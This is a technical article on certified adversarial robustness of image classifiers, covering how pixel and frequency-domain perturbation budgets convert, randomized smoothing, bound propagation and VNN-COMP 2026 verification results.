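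p' = ½(258 − 6 + 2 + 18) = 136
q' = ½(258 + 6 + 2 − 18) = 124
r' = ½(258 − 6 − 2 − 18) = 116
s' = ½(258 + 6 − 2 + 18) = 140

Three pixels are back where they started and the first has moved by 16. No coefficient changed by more than 8, but one pixel changed by twice that. The length is 16 on both sides, since √(4 × 8²) = 16. (The appendix of *T-MLA* prints the inverse without the ½, and anyone who copies it will get an image twice as bright.)

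Deng and colleagues write the one-dimensional Haar coefficients as the sum and difference of two neighbouring values, each divided by √2. With only two pixels, the changes allowed by an ℓ∞ pixel budget form a square. The same budget on coefficients gives a square of the same size, turned by 45 degrees, whose corners reach √2 times as far along the pixel axes as the first square does. In higher dimensions the two sets still have the same volume and their corners are equally far from the centre, but the corners of the coefficient set stick out much further past the pixel set.

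For a general W, the change at pixel i is

δᵢ = W₁ᵢc₁ + W₂ᵢc₂ + … + Wₙᵢcₙ.

If every coefficient may change by up to ε, the attacker moves this pixel furthest by giving each cₖ the size ε and the sign of Wₖᵢ, so that all the terms push the same way. The largest possible pixel change is then

ε × maxᵢ ( |W₁ᵢ| + |W₂ᵢ| + … + |Wₙᵢ| ),

which is ε times the largest absolute row sum of Wᵀ. This is the operator norm of Wᵀ when ℓ∞ measures both its input and its output. Each row has length 1, so its absolute sum is at most √n, where n is the number of coefficients that affect the pixel.

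**Haar.** At level j, three detail coefficients affect a given pixel, each with weight 2⁻ʲ. After J levels there is also one average, with weight 2⁻ᴶ. The row sum is

3(½ + ¼ + … + 2⁻ᴶ) + 2⁻ᴶ = 3 − 2¹⁻ᴶ,

or 2 for one level, 2.5 for two and 2.75 for three. It never reaches 3, however large the image. In *FABLE* the Haar step also runs along time, so eight coefficients with weight 1/√8 affect each value, and the one-level constant rises to 2.83.

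**DCT.** For an 8 × 8 block, start with one dimension. At the first pixel the absolute weights add up to

√(1/8) + ½( cos(π/16) + cos(2π/16) + … + cos(7π/16) ) ≈ 0.354 + 2.288 = 2.642.

The other pixels have the same seven cosines, apart from order and sign, so their sums are the same. In two dimensions, each weight is a product of two one-dimensional weights, so the sums multiply to give 2.642² ≈ 6.98. The same calculation gives 5.144² ≈ 26.5 for a DCT over a whole 32 × 32 image, and about 182 for 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for photo classifiers.

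The DCT constants are so much larger because every DCT pattern covers the whole block. All 64 coefficients can affect the same pixel, whereas only ten can in a three-level Haar transform.

Dividing a pixel budget by these constants gives the coefficient budget that it covers. A proof for 8/255 in pixels covers every coefficient change up to

8/255 ÷ 2.75 ≈ 2.9/255 for the three-level Haar transform,

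8/255 ÷ 6.98 ≈ 1.15/255 for the 8 × 8 DCT, and

8/255 ÷ 26.5 ≈ 0.30/255 for the 32 × 32 DCT.

The last figure is very small. A pixel value has to move by at least half a grey level before the stored image changes. By Parseval's identity, a budget of 0.30/255 can change at most 374 of the 1,024 stored values in a colour channel.

The worst case also produces an odd-looking image. For the 8 × 8 DCT, the attacker reaches it at the top left pixel by adding ε to all 64 coefficients. The total squared change is 64ε², and about three quarters of it (48.7ε²) falls on that one pixel. The other pixels have a root-mean-square change of about 0.5ε. If the signs were random instead, a typical pixel would change by about ε. Isolated bright dots may be of little use in attacking a classifier, so the constants limit what an attack can do but are a poor guide to what it will look like.

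### From pixels back to coefficients

In the other direction the relevant number is the largest absolute row sum of W itself. Raising every pixel of an 8 × 8 block by 8/255 moves the DC coefficient by

64 × ⅛ × 8/255 = 64/255.

A pixel budget of ε can change any one coefficient of the 64-pixel block by at least 6.57ε, but none by more than √64 ε = 8ε. For the Haar transform, the same budget can change a coefficient at level j by up to 2ʲε, so the finest details change by at most 2ε and the averages of a three-level transform by at most 8ε.

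A proof for coefficient changes therefore also covers only small pixel changes. If a classifier were certified for changes of up to 8/255 in every 8 × 8 DCT coefficient, the proof would cover changes of only up to 1/255 in each pixel.

The ℓ2 norm offers a way round. If m coefficients may each change by ε, the change has a length of at most ε√m, in coefficients and in pixels alike. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore covers a budget on all 3,072 coefficients of

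0.5 ÷ √3072 ≈ 0.0090 ≈ 2.3/255.

That is nearly eight times what the ℓ∞ proof for 8/255 covers with the 32 × 32 DCT, but slightly less than it covers with the three-level Haar transform. Anyone with both proofs for the same network can compute both figures and use the larger.

Both proofs cover a larger budget per coefficient when the attacker can change only a few coefficients. Suppose the attacker can change only the 16 lowest-frequency coefficients of the 32 × 32 DCT in each colour channel, or 48 in all. The row sum then falls from 26.5 to 0.85, so the pixel proof for 8/255 covers changes of up to 9.4/255 in each of those coefficients. The ℓ2 proof for 0.5 covers changes of up to 18.4/255, because only 48 coefficients contribute to the ℓ2 norm.

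### Transforms that are not orthonormal

Everything above depends on the scaling of W, and much software scales it differently. Wang and colleagues define the Fourier transform without a scale factor and put a factor of 1/n in the inverse, as NumPy and PyTorch do by default. A change in the coefficients is then √n times as long as the corresponding change in the pixels. For a 32 × 32 channel, √n is 32, so a coefficient change of length 1 produces a pixel change of length 1/32.

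The ℓ∞ constant also depends on the scaling convention. If the inverse transform averages the n terms, each of size at most ε, no pixel changes by more than ε. With orthonormal scaling, the bound is 32ε. Readers of a paper that reports "ε = 8/255 on Fourier coefficients" therefore have to check the code, because the largest pixel change is 8/255 with the averaging inverse but 256/255 with orthonormal scaling, which exceeds the full pixel range.

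Some wavelets aren't orthonormal under any scaling. Biorthogonal wavelets, which JPEG 2000 uses, have one set of patterns for computing the coefficients and another for rebuilding the image. Parseval's identity gives way to a pair of inequalities,

A‖x‖₂² ≤ ‖Wx‖₂² ≤ B‖x‖₂² for every image x,

where A and B are the frame bounds. If c is the change in coefficients, the length of the pixel change lies between ‖c‖₂/√B and ‖c‖₂/√A.

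Suppose a transform maps two pixels p and q to their average (p + q)/2 and their difference p − q. Its bounds are A = ½ and B = 2. Raising the average by 1 raises both pixels by 1, a change of length √2. Raising the difference by 1 moves the pixels half a level in opposite directions, a change of length 1/√2. The same coefficient budget therefore allows a pixel change twice as long in one direction as in the other. A defender should use the larger factor, 1/√A.

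A transform can also produce more coefficients than there are pixels. Kulkarni and Vidakovic describe the 2ᴸ shifted versions of an L-level wavelet transform, which differ in whether they keep the even- or odd-numbered coefficients at each level. Stacking M of these versions gives A = B = M. Most changes to the stacked coefficients don't correspond to any image, because they make the versions inconsistent with one another. The usual inverse removes these inconsistencies by averaging, so the upper limit ‖c‖₂/√M still holds but the lower limit doesn't.

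The one-level constant depends on filter length even among orthonormal wavelets. Santamaria-Pang and colleagues use a Daubechies wavelet with four filter values, 0.483, 0.837, 0.224 and −0.129. Their absolute values add up to 1.673, so the constant is 1.673² ≈ 2.80, compared with 2 for the two-value Haar filter.

Colour adds another factor. JPEG converts red, green and blue into a brightness value Y and two colour differences, Cb and Cr, before it applies the DCT. The way back is

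R = Y + 1.402 Cr
G = Y − 0.344 Cb − 0.714 Cr
B = Y + 1.772 Cb

If Y, Cb and Cr may each change by up to ε, blue can change by up to 2.77ε. With the 8 × 8 DCT, the factor rises to 2.77 × 6.98 ≈ 19.3, so the pixel proof for 8/255 covers coefficient changes of only up to 0.41/255. The conversion also makes the change between 1.24 and 2.18 times as long in red, green and blue as in Y, Cb and Cr. JPEG usually also stores the colour differences at half resolution in each direction. If the decoder copies each stored value to four pixels, this doubles the length of the colour part of the change.

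### Clipping and sign steps

After the inverse transform, some pixels may lie outside the valid range, and the attack program clips them to 0 or 1. The clean pixel values were inside the range, so clipping moves each out-of-range pixel closer to its clean value. All the upper limits on pixel change therefore still hold.

Clipping can, however, increase the change in a coefficient. If an attacker with a coefficient budget of 8 raises LL, LH and HL by 8 and lowers HH by 8 in the earlier 2 × 2 Haar block, the first three pixels rise by 8 and the fourth falls by 8. If the fourth pixel was already black, clipping cancels its change, leaving pixel changes of 8, 8, 8 and 0. The LL coefficient has then changed by ½ × 24 = 12, which exceeds the budget even though no pixel changed by more than 8.

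"A coefficient budget of ε" can mean two sets of images. One contains all valid images whose coefficients lie within ε of the clean image's. The other contains the images an attacker can produce by changing coefficients within ε and then clipping the pixel values. A pixel proof that covers the unclipped changes covers both sets, but anyone computing a proof directly for coefficients has to specify which set it covers.

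*FABLE* includes a stricter kind of clipping that keeps every pixel value within ε of the original after each inverse transform. The result lies inside an ordinary ℓ∞ ball of radius ε however the attacker changed the wavelet coefficients, so a pixel-space certificate for that radius would apply without conversion.

The same is true of many attacks that their papers describe as frequency attacks. Maiya and colleagues restrict projected gradient descent to a chosen band of DCT frequencies. Before each step they remove frequencies outside the band from the gradient, but they still measure the budget in pixels. For ℓ2 budgets the step remains inside the band. For ℓ∞ budgets the attack takes the sign of each pixel's gradient, which pushes part of the change into other frequencies, as they acknowledge. They keep the sign step for compatibility with AutoAttack.

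The size of the leak can be calculated for the slowest cosine on eight pixels (pattern 1), which falls smoothly from positive to negative. Its signs are + + + + − − − −, a sharp step. In the DCT of that step, 82% of the squared length belongs to pattern 1, 10% to pattern 3, and the rest to patterns 5 and 7. For the corresponding pattern on an 8 × 8 block, the original pattern keeps only 0.82² ≈ 67%, so about a third of the squared length of a nominally low-frequency step falls on other patterns. A proof limited to the chosen band would therefore not cover this attack.

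### Budgets that vary between coefficients

One ε for all coefficients is convenient but rarely natural, since averages are large and most details are close to zero. If subband b has its own budget ε_b, each term in the row sum takes the budget of its subband. For a three-level Haar transform with one detail budget per level, the largest pixel change is

(3/2)ε₁ + (3/4)ε₂ + (3/8)ε₃ + (1/8)ε_avg,

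with level 1 the finest.

*T-MLA*, an attack on neural image compressors, sets its budgets by a rule that Kalmykov and colleagues call variance-scaled. From each level to the next coarser one the budget shrinks by a factor of 1.8. They base the factor on the growth of the coefficients themselves, which is 2 in theory and about 1.9 in the photographs they measured. With their settings the detail budgets are 0.097, 0.054 and 0.03, and the averages get 0.017. The formula gives

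0.146 + 0.041 + 0.011 + 0.002 ≈ 0.20,

or about 51 grey levels. Nearly three quarters of that comes from the finest details. Level-1 details can range from −1 to 1 and level-3 details from −4 to 4, so the finest may change by almost 10% of their maximum and the coarsest by less than 1%.

The attack stays far below this limit. It also targets a fixed similarity between the clean and altered images, and the similarity it reached corresponds to a root-mean-square change of less than one grey level. A pixel-space certificate covering the stated budget would have to allow for changes far larger than any the attack makes, so in cases like this the similarity target, converted to an ℓ2 length, describes the attacker better than the budget does.

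Maiya and colleagues also train networks with budgets of ε/4, ε/3, ε/2 and ε for four frequency bands. If all four bands reach their limits at the same pixel, the total change is 2.08ε, so limiting each band to ε or less doesn't keep the sum within ε.

**Multiplicative budgets.** An attacker may instead scale each coefficient w by a factor between 1 − μ and 1 + μ. Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Model Generalization by On-manifold Adversarial Augmentation in the Frequency Domain*, do this to create training images, because a coefficient that is zero stays zero and smooth areas stay smooth. By Parseval's identity the change has length at most

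‖δ‖₂ ≤ μ‖Wx‖₂ = μ‖x‖₂.

The limit depends on the image, so an attacker can change a bright picture a great deal but can't change a black one at all. In the earlier Haar block, with coefficients 250, −14, −6 and 10, a factor of 10% allows changes of up to 25, 1.4, 0.6 and 1. A pixel can therefore move by up to ½ × 28 = 14 levels, almost all of it from a change in average brightness.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by taking small steps in the coarse subbands. Their preferred step sizes are 0.30 for the finest details and 0.015 for the averages. If these were used as limits on the same block, the average could change by 3.75 and the three details by 4.2, 1.8 and 3. A pixel could then change by up to 6.4 levels, mostly because of the details.

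They also derive a multiplicative budget from a pixel budget, but they leave two constants in the result, P and Q, unspecified. For ℓ∞ budgets, P is 1, because no entry of a vector is larger in absolute value than the vector's ℓ2 norm, and Q is √n, where n is the number of entries. For one channel of a 224 × 224 image, PQ is therefore 224. The row sum for the finest Haar details is 2, so a bound derived through the ℓ2 norm would be over a hundred times too loose for those coefficients.

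**JPEG steps.** JPEG divides each DCT coefficient by an entry in a quantisation table and rounds the result to a whole number, so the step size depends on the frequency. In the standard brightness table at quality 50, the entry is 16 for the DC coefficient and 99 for the highest frequency. The DC pattern is ⅛ everywhere, so one step moves every pixel in the block by 16/8 = 2 grey levels. The highest-frequency pattern reaches 0.24 near the centre of the block, so one step moves the pixels there by up to 0.24 × 99 ≈ 24 levels. The largest entry in the table, 121, is for a slightly lower frequency, where one step moves pixels by up to about 27 levels.

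If all 64 coefficients may change by one step at once, the corner pixel can in principle change by 293 levels, more than the difference between black and white. A budget of one step at quality 50 therefore does not usefully limit how much a single pixel can change.

*DCT-Shield* (Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), which alters photographs so that image-editing models fail on them, sets its budget in such steps. It allows each coefficient to change by one step at quality 95. With the usual scaling, quality 95 divides the table by about ten, so one step moves pixels by about a quarter of a level for the DC coefficient and 2.4 levels for the highest frequency. Changing all 64 coefficients together could still move the corner pixel by roughly 30 levels, counting brightness alone. The rival methods in the paper's tests had a pixel budget of 16 levels and left more visible traces. This comparison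 supports Bala and colleagues' argument that pixel budgets are a bad measure of visibility.

If the budget is set in JPEG steps, a change of less than half a step can vanish when someone saves the image again at the same quality, so Bala and colleagues require at least one full step. The attacker also starts from the rounded coefficients, so even with no perturbation the output is a compressed copy of x, in which each coefficient may be off by up to half a step. A pixel proof centred on the uncompressed image has to cover this rounding error too, so one step of attack can amount to one and a half steps of change.

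### Conversion table

The table covers one colour channel, with the same budget on every coefficient. The transforms are orthonormal unless noted otherwise. The third column gives the coefficient budget that a pixel-space proof for 8/255 covers. The fourth gives the most that a pixel budget of ε can change any one coefficient.

| Transform | Largest pixel change for coefficient budget ε | Coefficient budget covered by a pixel proof for 8/255 | Largest coefficient change for pixel budget ε |
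|---|---|---|---|
| Haar, 1 level | 2ε | 4/255 | 2ε |
| Haar, 2 levels | 2.5ε | 3.2/255 | 4ε |
| Haar, 3 levels | 2.75ε | 2.9/255 | 8ε |
| Haar, 5 levels | 2.94ε | 2.7/255 | 32ε |
| Daubechies, 4 filter values, 1 level | 2.80ε | 2.9/255 | 2.80ε |
| DCT, 8 × 8 blocks | 6.98ε | 1.15/255 | 8ε |
| DCT, 8 × 8 blocks, on Y, Cb and Cr at full resolution | 19.3ε | 0.41/255 | 8ε |
| DCT, 32 × 32 | 26.5ε | 0.30/255 | 32ε |
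| DCT, 224 × 224 | 182ε | 0.04/255 | 224ε |
| Fourier, 32 × 32 | 32ε | 0.25/255 | 32ε |
| Fourier, 32 × 32, unscaled | ε | 8/255 | 1,024ε |

For ℓ2 budgets, the factor is 1 in every row except two. The pixel change can be up to 2.18 times as large in ℓ2 norm as the coefficient change with Y, Cb and Cr, and it is 1/32 as large with the unscaled Fourier transform.

Suppose a threat model lets an attacker change every 8 × 8 DCT coefficient by up to 4/255. The table gives a largest pixel change of 4 × 6.98 ≈ 28 levels, so a pixel proof would have to cover changes of up to 28/255. That is unreasonable on CIFAR-10, because attackers with a pixel budget of 25/255 can already change what people see in the picture. The proof would also cover far more than the threat model allows, since for each block the pixel set has about 10⁵⁴ times the volume of the coefficient set inside it. A classifier could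 fail somewhere in that larger set and still be right on every image the attacker is allowed to make, and the conversion constants alone aren't enough to determine whether it is.

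## How certificates are computed for pixel budgets

Every conversion between coefficient and pixel budgets starts from a proof about pixels, and most such proofs use one of three methods. Randomized smoothing derives a certified radius from a vote over noisy copies of the image. Bound propagation works layer by layer to compute limits on the network's outputs over the whole perturbation set. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit how much each layer's output can change when its input changes, so if one label's score leads by a large enough margin at x, nearby images are guaranteed to get the same label.

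### Randomized smoothing: the vote and the radius

Randomized smoothing starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a new classifier g from it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define

g(x) = the label c for which P( f(x + η) = c ) is largest, with η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise η adds an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation σ to every value in the image. Let pA be the probability that f returns the most common label, A, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Nobody can compute these exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them:

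1. Run f on about 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as A.
2. Run f on N new noisy copies, often 100,000, and count how many receive label A.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on pA. The bound fails with a small probability α, usually 0.001.
4. Use 1 minus that bound as an upper bound on pB. If the bound on pA exceeds ½, return A and a radius. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because the label that leads in a small sample may owe part of its lead to luck, so counting the same votes again would overstate pA. The certified radius, in ℓ2, is

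R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. When pB = 1 − pA, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Suppose σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326, so

R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

To get a lower bound of 0.99 from 100,000 copies, about 99,100 of them have to receive label A.

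Step 4 can certify less robustness than the full formula. If the true shares were 45% for A and 30% for the runner-up, the full formula would give R ≈ 0.2σ, but the program would abstain because A has less than half the votes.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The formula holds for any base classifier f with the given vote shares at x. Cohen and colleagues prove this by finding the classifier with those shares that does worst when the attacker moves the image to x + δ.

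Noise can carry both x and x + δ to any point z, but with different probability densities. The density from x + δ divided by the density from x is

exp( ( δ·(z − x) − ½‖δ‖² ) / σ² ),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst f must return A on a share pA of the noise around x, and should lose as many of those votes as possible around x + δ. It does so by returning A at the points where the ratio is smallest. These points fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

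The rest takes place along a single line. For f to have a share pA at x, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA). Moving the image towards the boundary by r = ‖δ‖ reduces the share of A to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ ).

By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ ). Label A stays ahead as long as

Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ,

and solving for r gives the formula for R. In the worked example, the share of A starts at 99%. In the worst case it falls to 91% after a shift of 0.5, to 63% after a shift of 1.0, and to 50% at 1.16.

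The half-space also shows that the formula cannot be improved. For every δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x but makes g change its label at x + δ. Real networks aren't half-spaces, so g is often robust beyond R, but proving that would take more information than the vote shares.

### The number of copies limits the radius

The radius would be infinite if pA were exactly 1, but no finite sample can establish that. If all N copies receive label A, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/N), so the largest radius the program can return is

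R_max = σΦ⁻¹( α^(1/N) ).

| Noisy copies | Largest radius at α = 0.001 | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certified radius than the one before. The practical way to certify a larger radius is to use more noise, which makes the images harder to classify. When Cohen and colleagues raised the noise's standard deviation, σ, from 0.25 to 1.00 on ImageNet, accuracy on clean images fell from 67% to 44%.

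In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) certified ImageNet classifiers with 10,000 copies per image. Their certified accuracy drops from 56% at a radius of 1.5 to 40% at 2.0. Because of the cap, the classifier with σ = 0.5 can't certify beyond 1.60, so the 40% figure comes from a less accurate classifier with σ = 1.0.

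### The √n barrier

An ℓ2 radius of 1.16 sounds generous until someone converts it to ℓ∞. As with coefficient budgets, the radius has to be divided by √n, where n is the number of values. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388. The worked example therefore covers

1.16 / 388 ≈ 0.003,

or about three quarters of a grey level. An attacker who changes every value by one level is already outside the certificate, although one who changes 87,000 of the 150,528 values by one level is still inside. On a 32 × 32 image the same radius covers 5.3 levels.

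Researchers call this the √n barrier. A better calculation from the same votes can't overcome it, because the half-space argument rules out certifying any change longer than R, including those at the corners of a larger ℓ∞ set. More noise doesn't help much either. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for a 224 × 224 image requires R = 12.2. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the noise level σ would have to be 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

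Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might suit other norms. They also argue that larger images tolerate more noise. Shrinking a noisy 224 × 224 image to 56 × 56 averages each block of 16 pixels into one, which divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. If σ could grow in proportion to the image's width, R would grow as fast as √n, and the ℓ∞ budget would stay the same at every resolution. By that rule, σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to 3.5 on an ImageNet image. But Hedayatnia and colleagues don't go above 1.0 on either dataset. Many of ImageNet's thousand classes differ only in fine detail, which noise probably destroys first.

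### Base classifiers that can cope with the noise

The proof works for any f, but a network trained only on clean images usually gets noisy ones wrong, so pA is small. Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images. A more recent approach puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Together they are still a function of the noisy image, so the proof applies unchanged.

Hedayatnia and colleagues denoise images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. For ImageNet, this model has 552 million parameters and runs once on each noisy copy, and a classifier with 87 million parameters then labels the output. Denoising errors can leave the image far from the original. To prepare the classifier for these errors, they adjust the noise on each training image to increase the classifier's loss, denoise the image and train the classifier on the result.

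At a radius of 0.5, this raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 74%, from 68% with ordinary random noise in the same set-up. Cohen and colleagues had reached 49% in 2019. The newer figures come from only 100 test images, so the six-point gain is six images, and the sampling error on 74% is about nine points either way. The gain over random noise could therefore be a sampling accident, though the 25-point gain since 2019 is much too large to be explained that way.

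### Bound propagation by hand

Bound propagation works on the network itself. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1
z₂ = x₁ − x₂
h₁ = max(z₁, 0), h₂ = max(z₂, 0)
margin = 0.25 − h₁ − h₂

The function max(z, 0), called ReLU, is the most common non-linear step in image networks. The network's label is correct when the margin is positive. At the clean input (0.5, 0.5), both neurons output 0, so the margin is 0.25. The attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, so each lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

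The simplest method tracks an interval for every quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so z₁ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does z₂. ReLU cuts off the negative part, which leaves h₁ and h₂ each between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least

0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15.

The bound is negative, so the method can't certify this image. In general, if each input i to a neuron has weight wᵢ and lies within rᵢ of its centre, the neuron's weighted sum lies within |w₁|r₁ + |w₂|r₂ + … of its own centre. Calculating these ranges takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

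The input is in fact safe. The bound assumes that h₁ and h₂ can reach 0.2 at the same time, but h₁ does so only at (0.6, 0.6) and h₂ only at (0.6, 0.4). Interval bounds ignore such dependencies between neurons, and the resulting error grows from layer to layer.

**Linear relaxation** keeps part of the connection. Over the range from −0.2 to 0.2, ReLU never rises above the straight line through its two end points, so

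h₁ ≤ ½(z₁ + 0.2) and h₂ ≤ ½(z₂ + 0.2).

Adding these and substituting for z₁ and z₂ makes x₂ cancel:

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ − 0.3 ≤ 0.3.

The margin is now at least −0.05, which is better but still negative.

For a general range from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). When the calculation needs a lower bound on a neuron instead, any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 will do. The program works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with a line, until it has a lower bound of the form v·x' + b on the margin. The smallest value of that bound over an ℓ∞ set of size ε is

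v·x + b − ε‖v‖₁.

For an ℓ2 budget, ‖v‖₂ replaces ‖v‖₁. The same method can therefore handle both norms, and it gives ℓ∞ certificates directly, without the factor of √n lost in converting from ℓ2.

### Branch and bound

A ReLU neuron is easy to handle when the sign of its input z is known, because it then outputs exactly 0 or exactly z. Branch and bound splits a neuron whose input has an unknown sign into these two cases and computes a new bound for each.

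- If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≤ 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.05. This case is safe.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = z₁. Keeping the line for h₂ gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.9 ≤ 0.3, so the bound on the margin is still −0.05, and the program has to split z₂ as well.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.05.
- If z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ + h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 0.2, so the margin is again at least 0.05.

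Every case is now safe, so the input has a certificate. The bound is exact because the margin equals 0.05 at (0.6, 0.6).

With k neurons of unknown sign, there can be 2ᵏ cases to check. Good bounds settle many of them early, as they did here for z₁ ≤ 0, but checking the rest can still take too long to be practical. Given unlimited time, the method finds either a proof or an adversarial image, so it is complete in principle, apart from rounding errors in the arithmetic.

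### VNN-COMP 2026

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, measures the progress of these methods. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

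The main track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, came first with a normalised score of 2,344. The α and β in its name refer to techniques for choosing the slopes of the lower lines and for feeding the case splits back into the bounds. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, ahead of PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months by having Anthropic's Claude Code write it. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in the main track, while α,β-CROWN gave one.

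α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples, which leaves 209 instances unsolved, counting the wrong answer. Six image-classification benchmarks account for 199 of these. The table gives its results on them and on VGG16, a large ImageNet network.

| Networks and images | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
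| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Fully connected networks, digits and CIFAR-10 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Networks trained for certification, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Networks with binary weights, traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

How hard a network is to certify depends on the perturbation budget and the network's operations as well as its size. VGG16 has 138 million parameters and the vision transformers have fewer than 80,000, but some of the VGG16 instances let the attacker change only a single pixel, while the transformer instances allow a change of 1/255 in every value. Transformers also contain multiplications and other non-linear steps that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU.

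The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, 77 more than the winner. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had removed images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example, so a false claim of proof would probably have gone undetected. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track, so its perfect score here is somewhat suspect.

The shares of instances solved are not certified accuracies. To make the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks harder, the α,β-CROWN team also removed images that a basic linear relaxation could certify.

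Ladner and colleagues give certified accuracies for the networks behind the certification benchmark. Researchers trained these networks with a loss that includes interval bounds, which makes them easier to certify. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timeouts (%) |
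|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

The wide CIFAR-10 network may be more robust at 2/255 than the standard one, although it looks worse. If every image on which the verifier timed out were robust, the wide network's accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. Only a faster verifier could settle which is better. The timeouts across all six networks used about 35 days of computing time.

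At 8/255, verification time hardly matters because few images time out. The larger limitation is that training for certification leaves only 57% accuracy on clean images. Networks that defend against attacks without a proof do much better under attack at this budget, and the best in Bunzel's catalogue keeps 75.28% accuracy. Better attacks may close some of the 40-point gap between that figure and certified accuracy, but undiscovered attacks probably don't account for most of it.

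### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For a network that turns an image x into a list of scores s(x), this means

‖s(x') − s(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖x' − x‖₂ for all x and x'.

Let the leading label A be ahead of the runner-up by a margin m. If the attacker's change has length r, no score can move by more than Lr. In the worst case A falls by that much and another label rises by that much, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Lr. The label therefore can't change while

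r < m / (2L).

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, use the radius m/(2L), but a larger one is also valid. The change in the full score vector has length at most Lr, so two scores can't both move by Lr. The lead shrinks most when the two scores move by equal amounts in opposite directions, in which case each moves by at most Lr/√2. The lead therefore shrinks by at most √2 Lr, and the radius becomes m/(√2 L). For scores of 3.1 and 1.9 and L = 1, the two formulas give 0.60 and 0.85.

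Multiplying all scores by 100 doesn't help, since L grows by the same factor as m.

Finding a good value of L is hard. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, and a linear layer's constant in ℓ2 is its operator norm. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the network, but it is often far larger than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten layers alternating this way, the product is 1,024, while the true constant is still 1.

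Designers therefore build the Lipschitz constraint into the network. LOT uses orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every vector and so have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. SLL is another 1-Lipschitz design. Once such a network is trained, computing a certificate takes only one run of the network and one division, with no random sampling. The certificate applies to the network itself.

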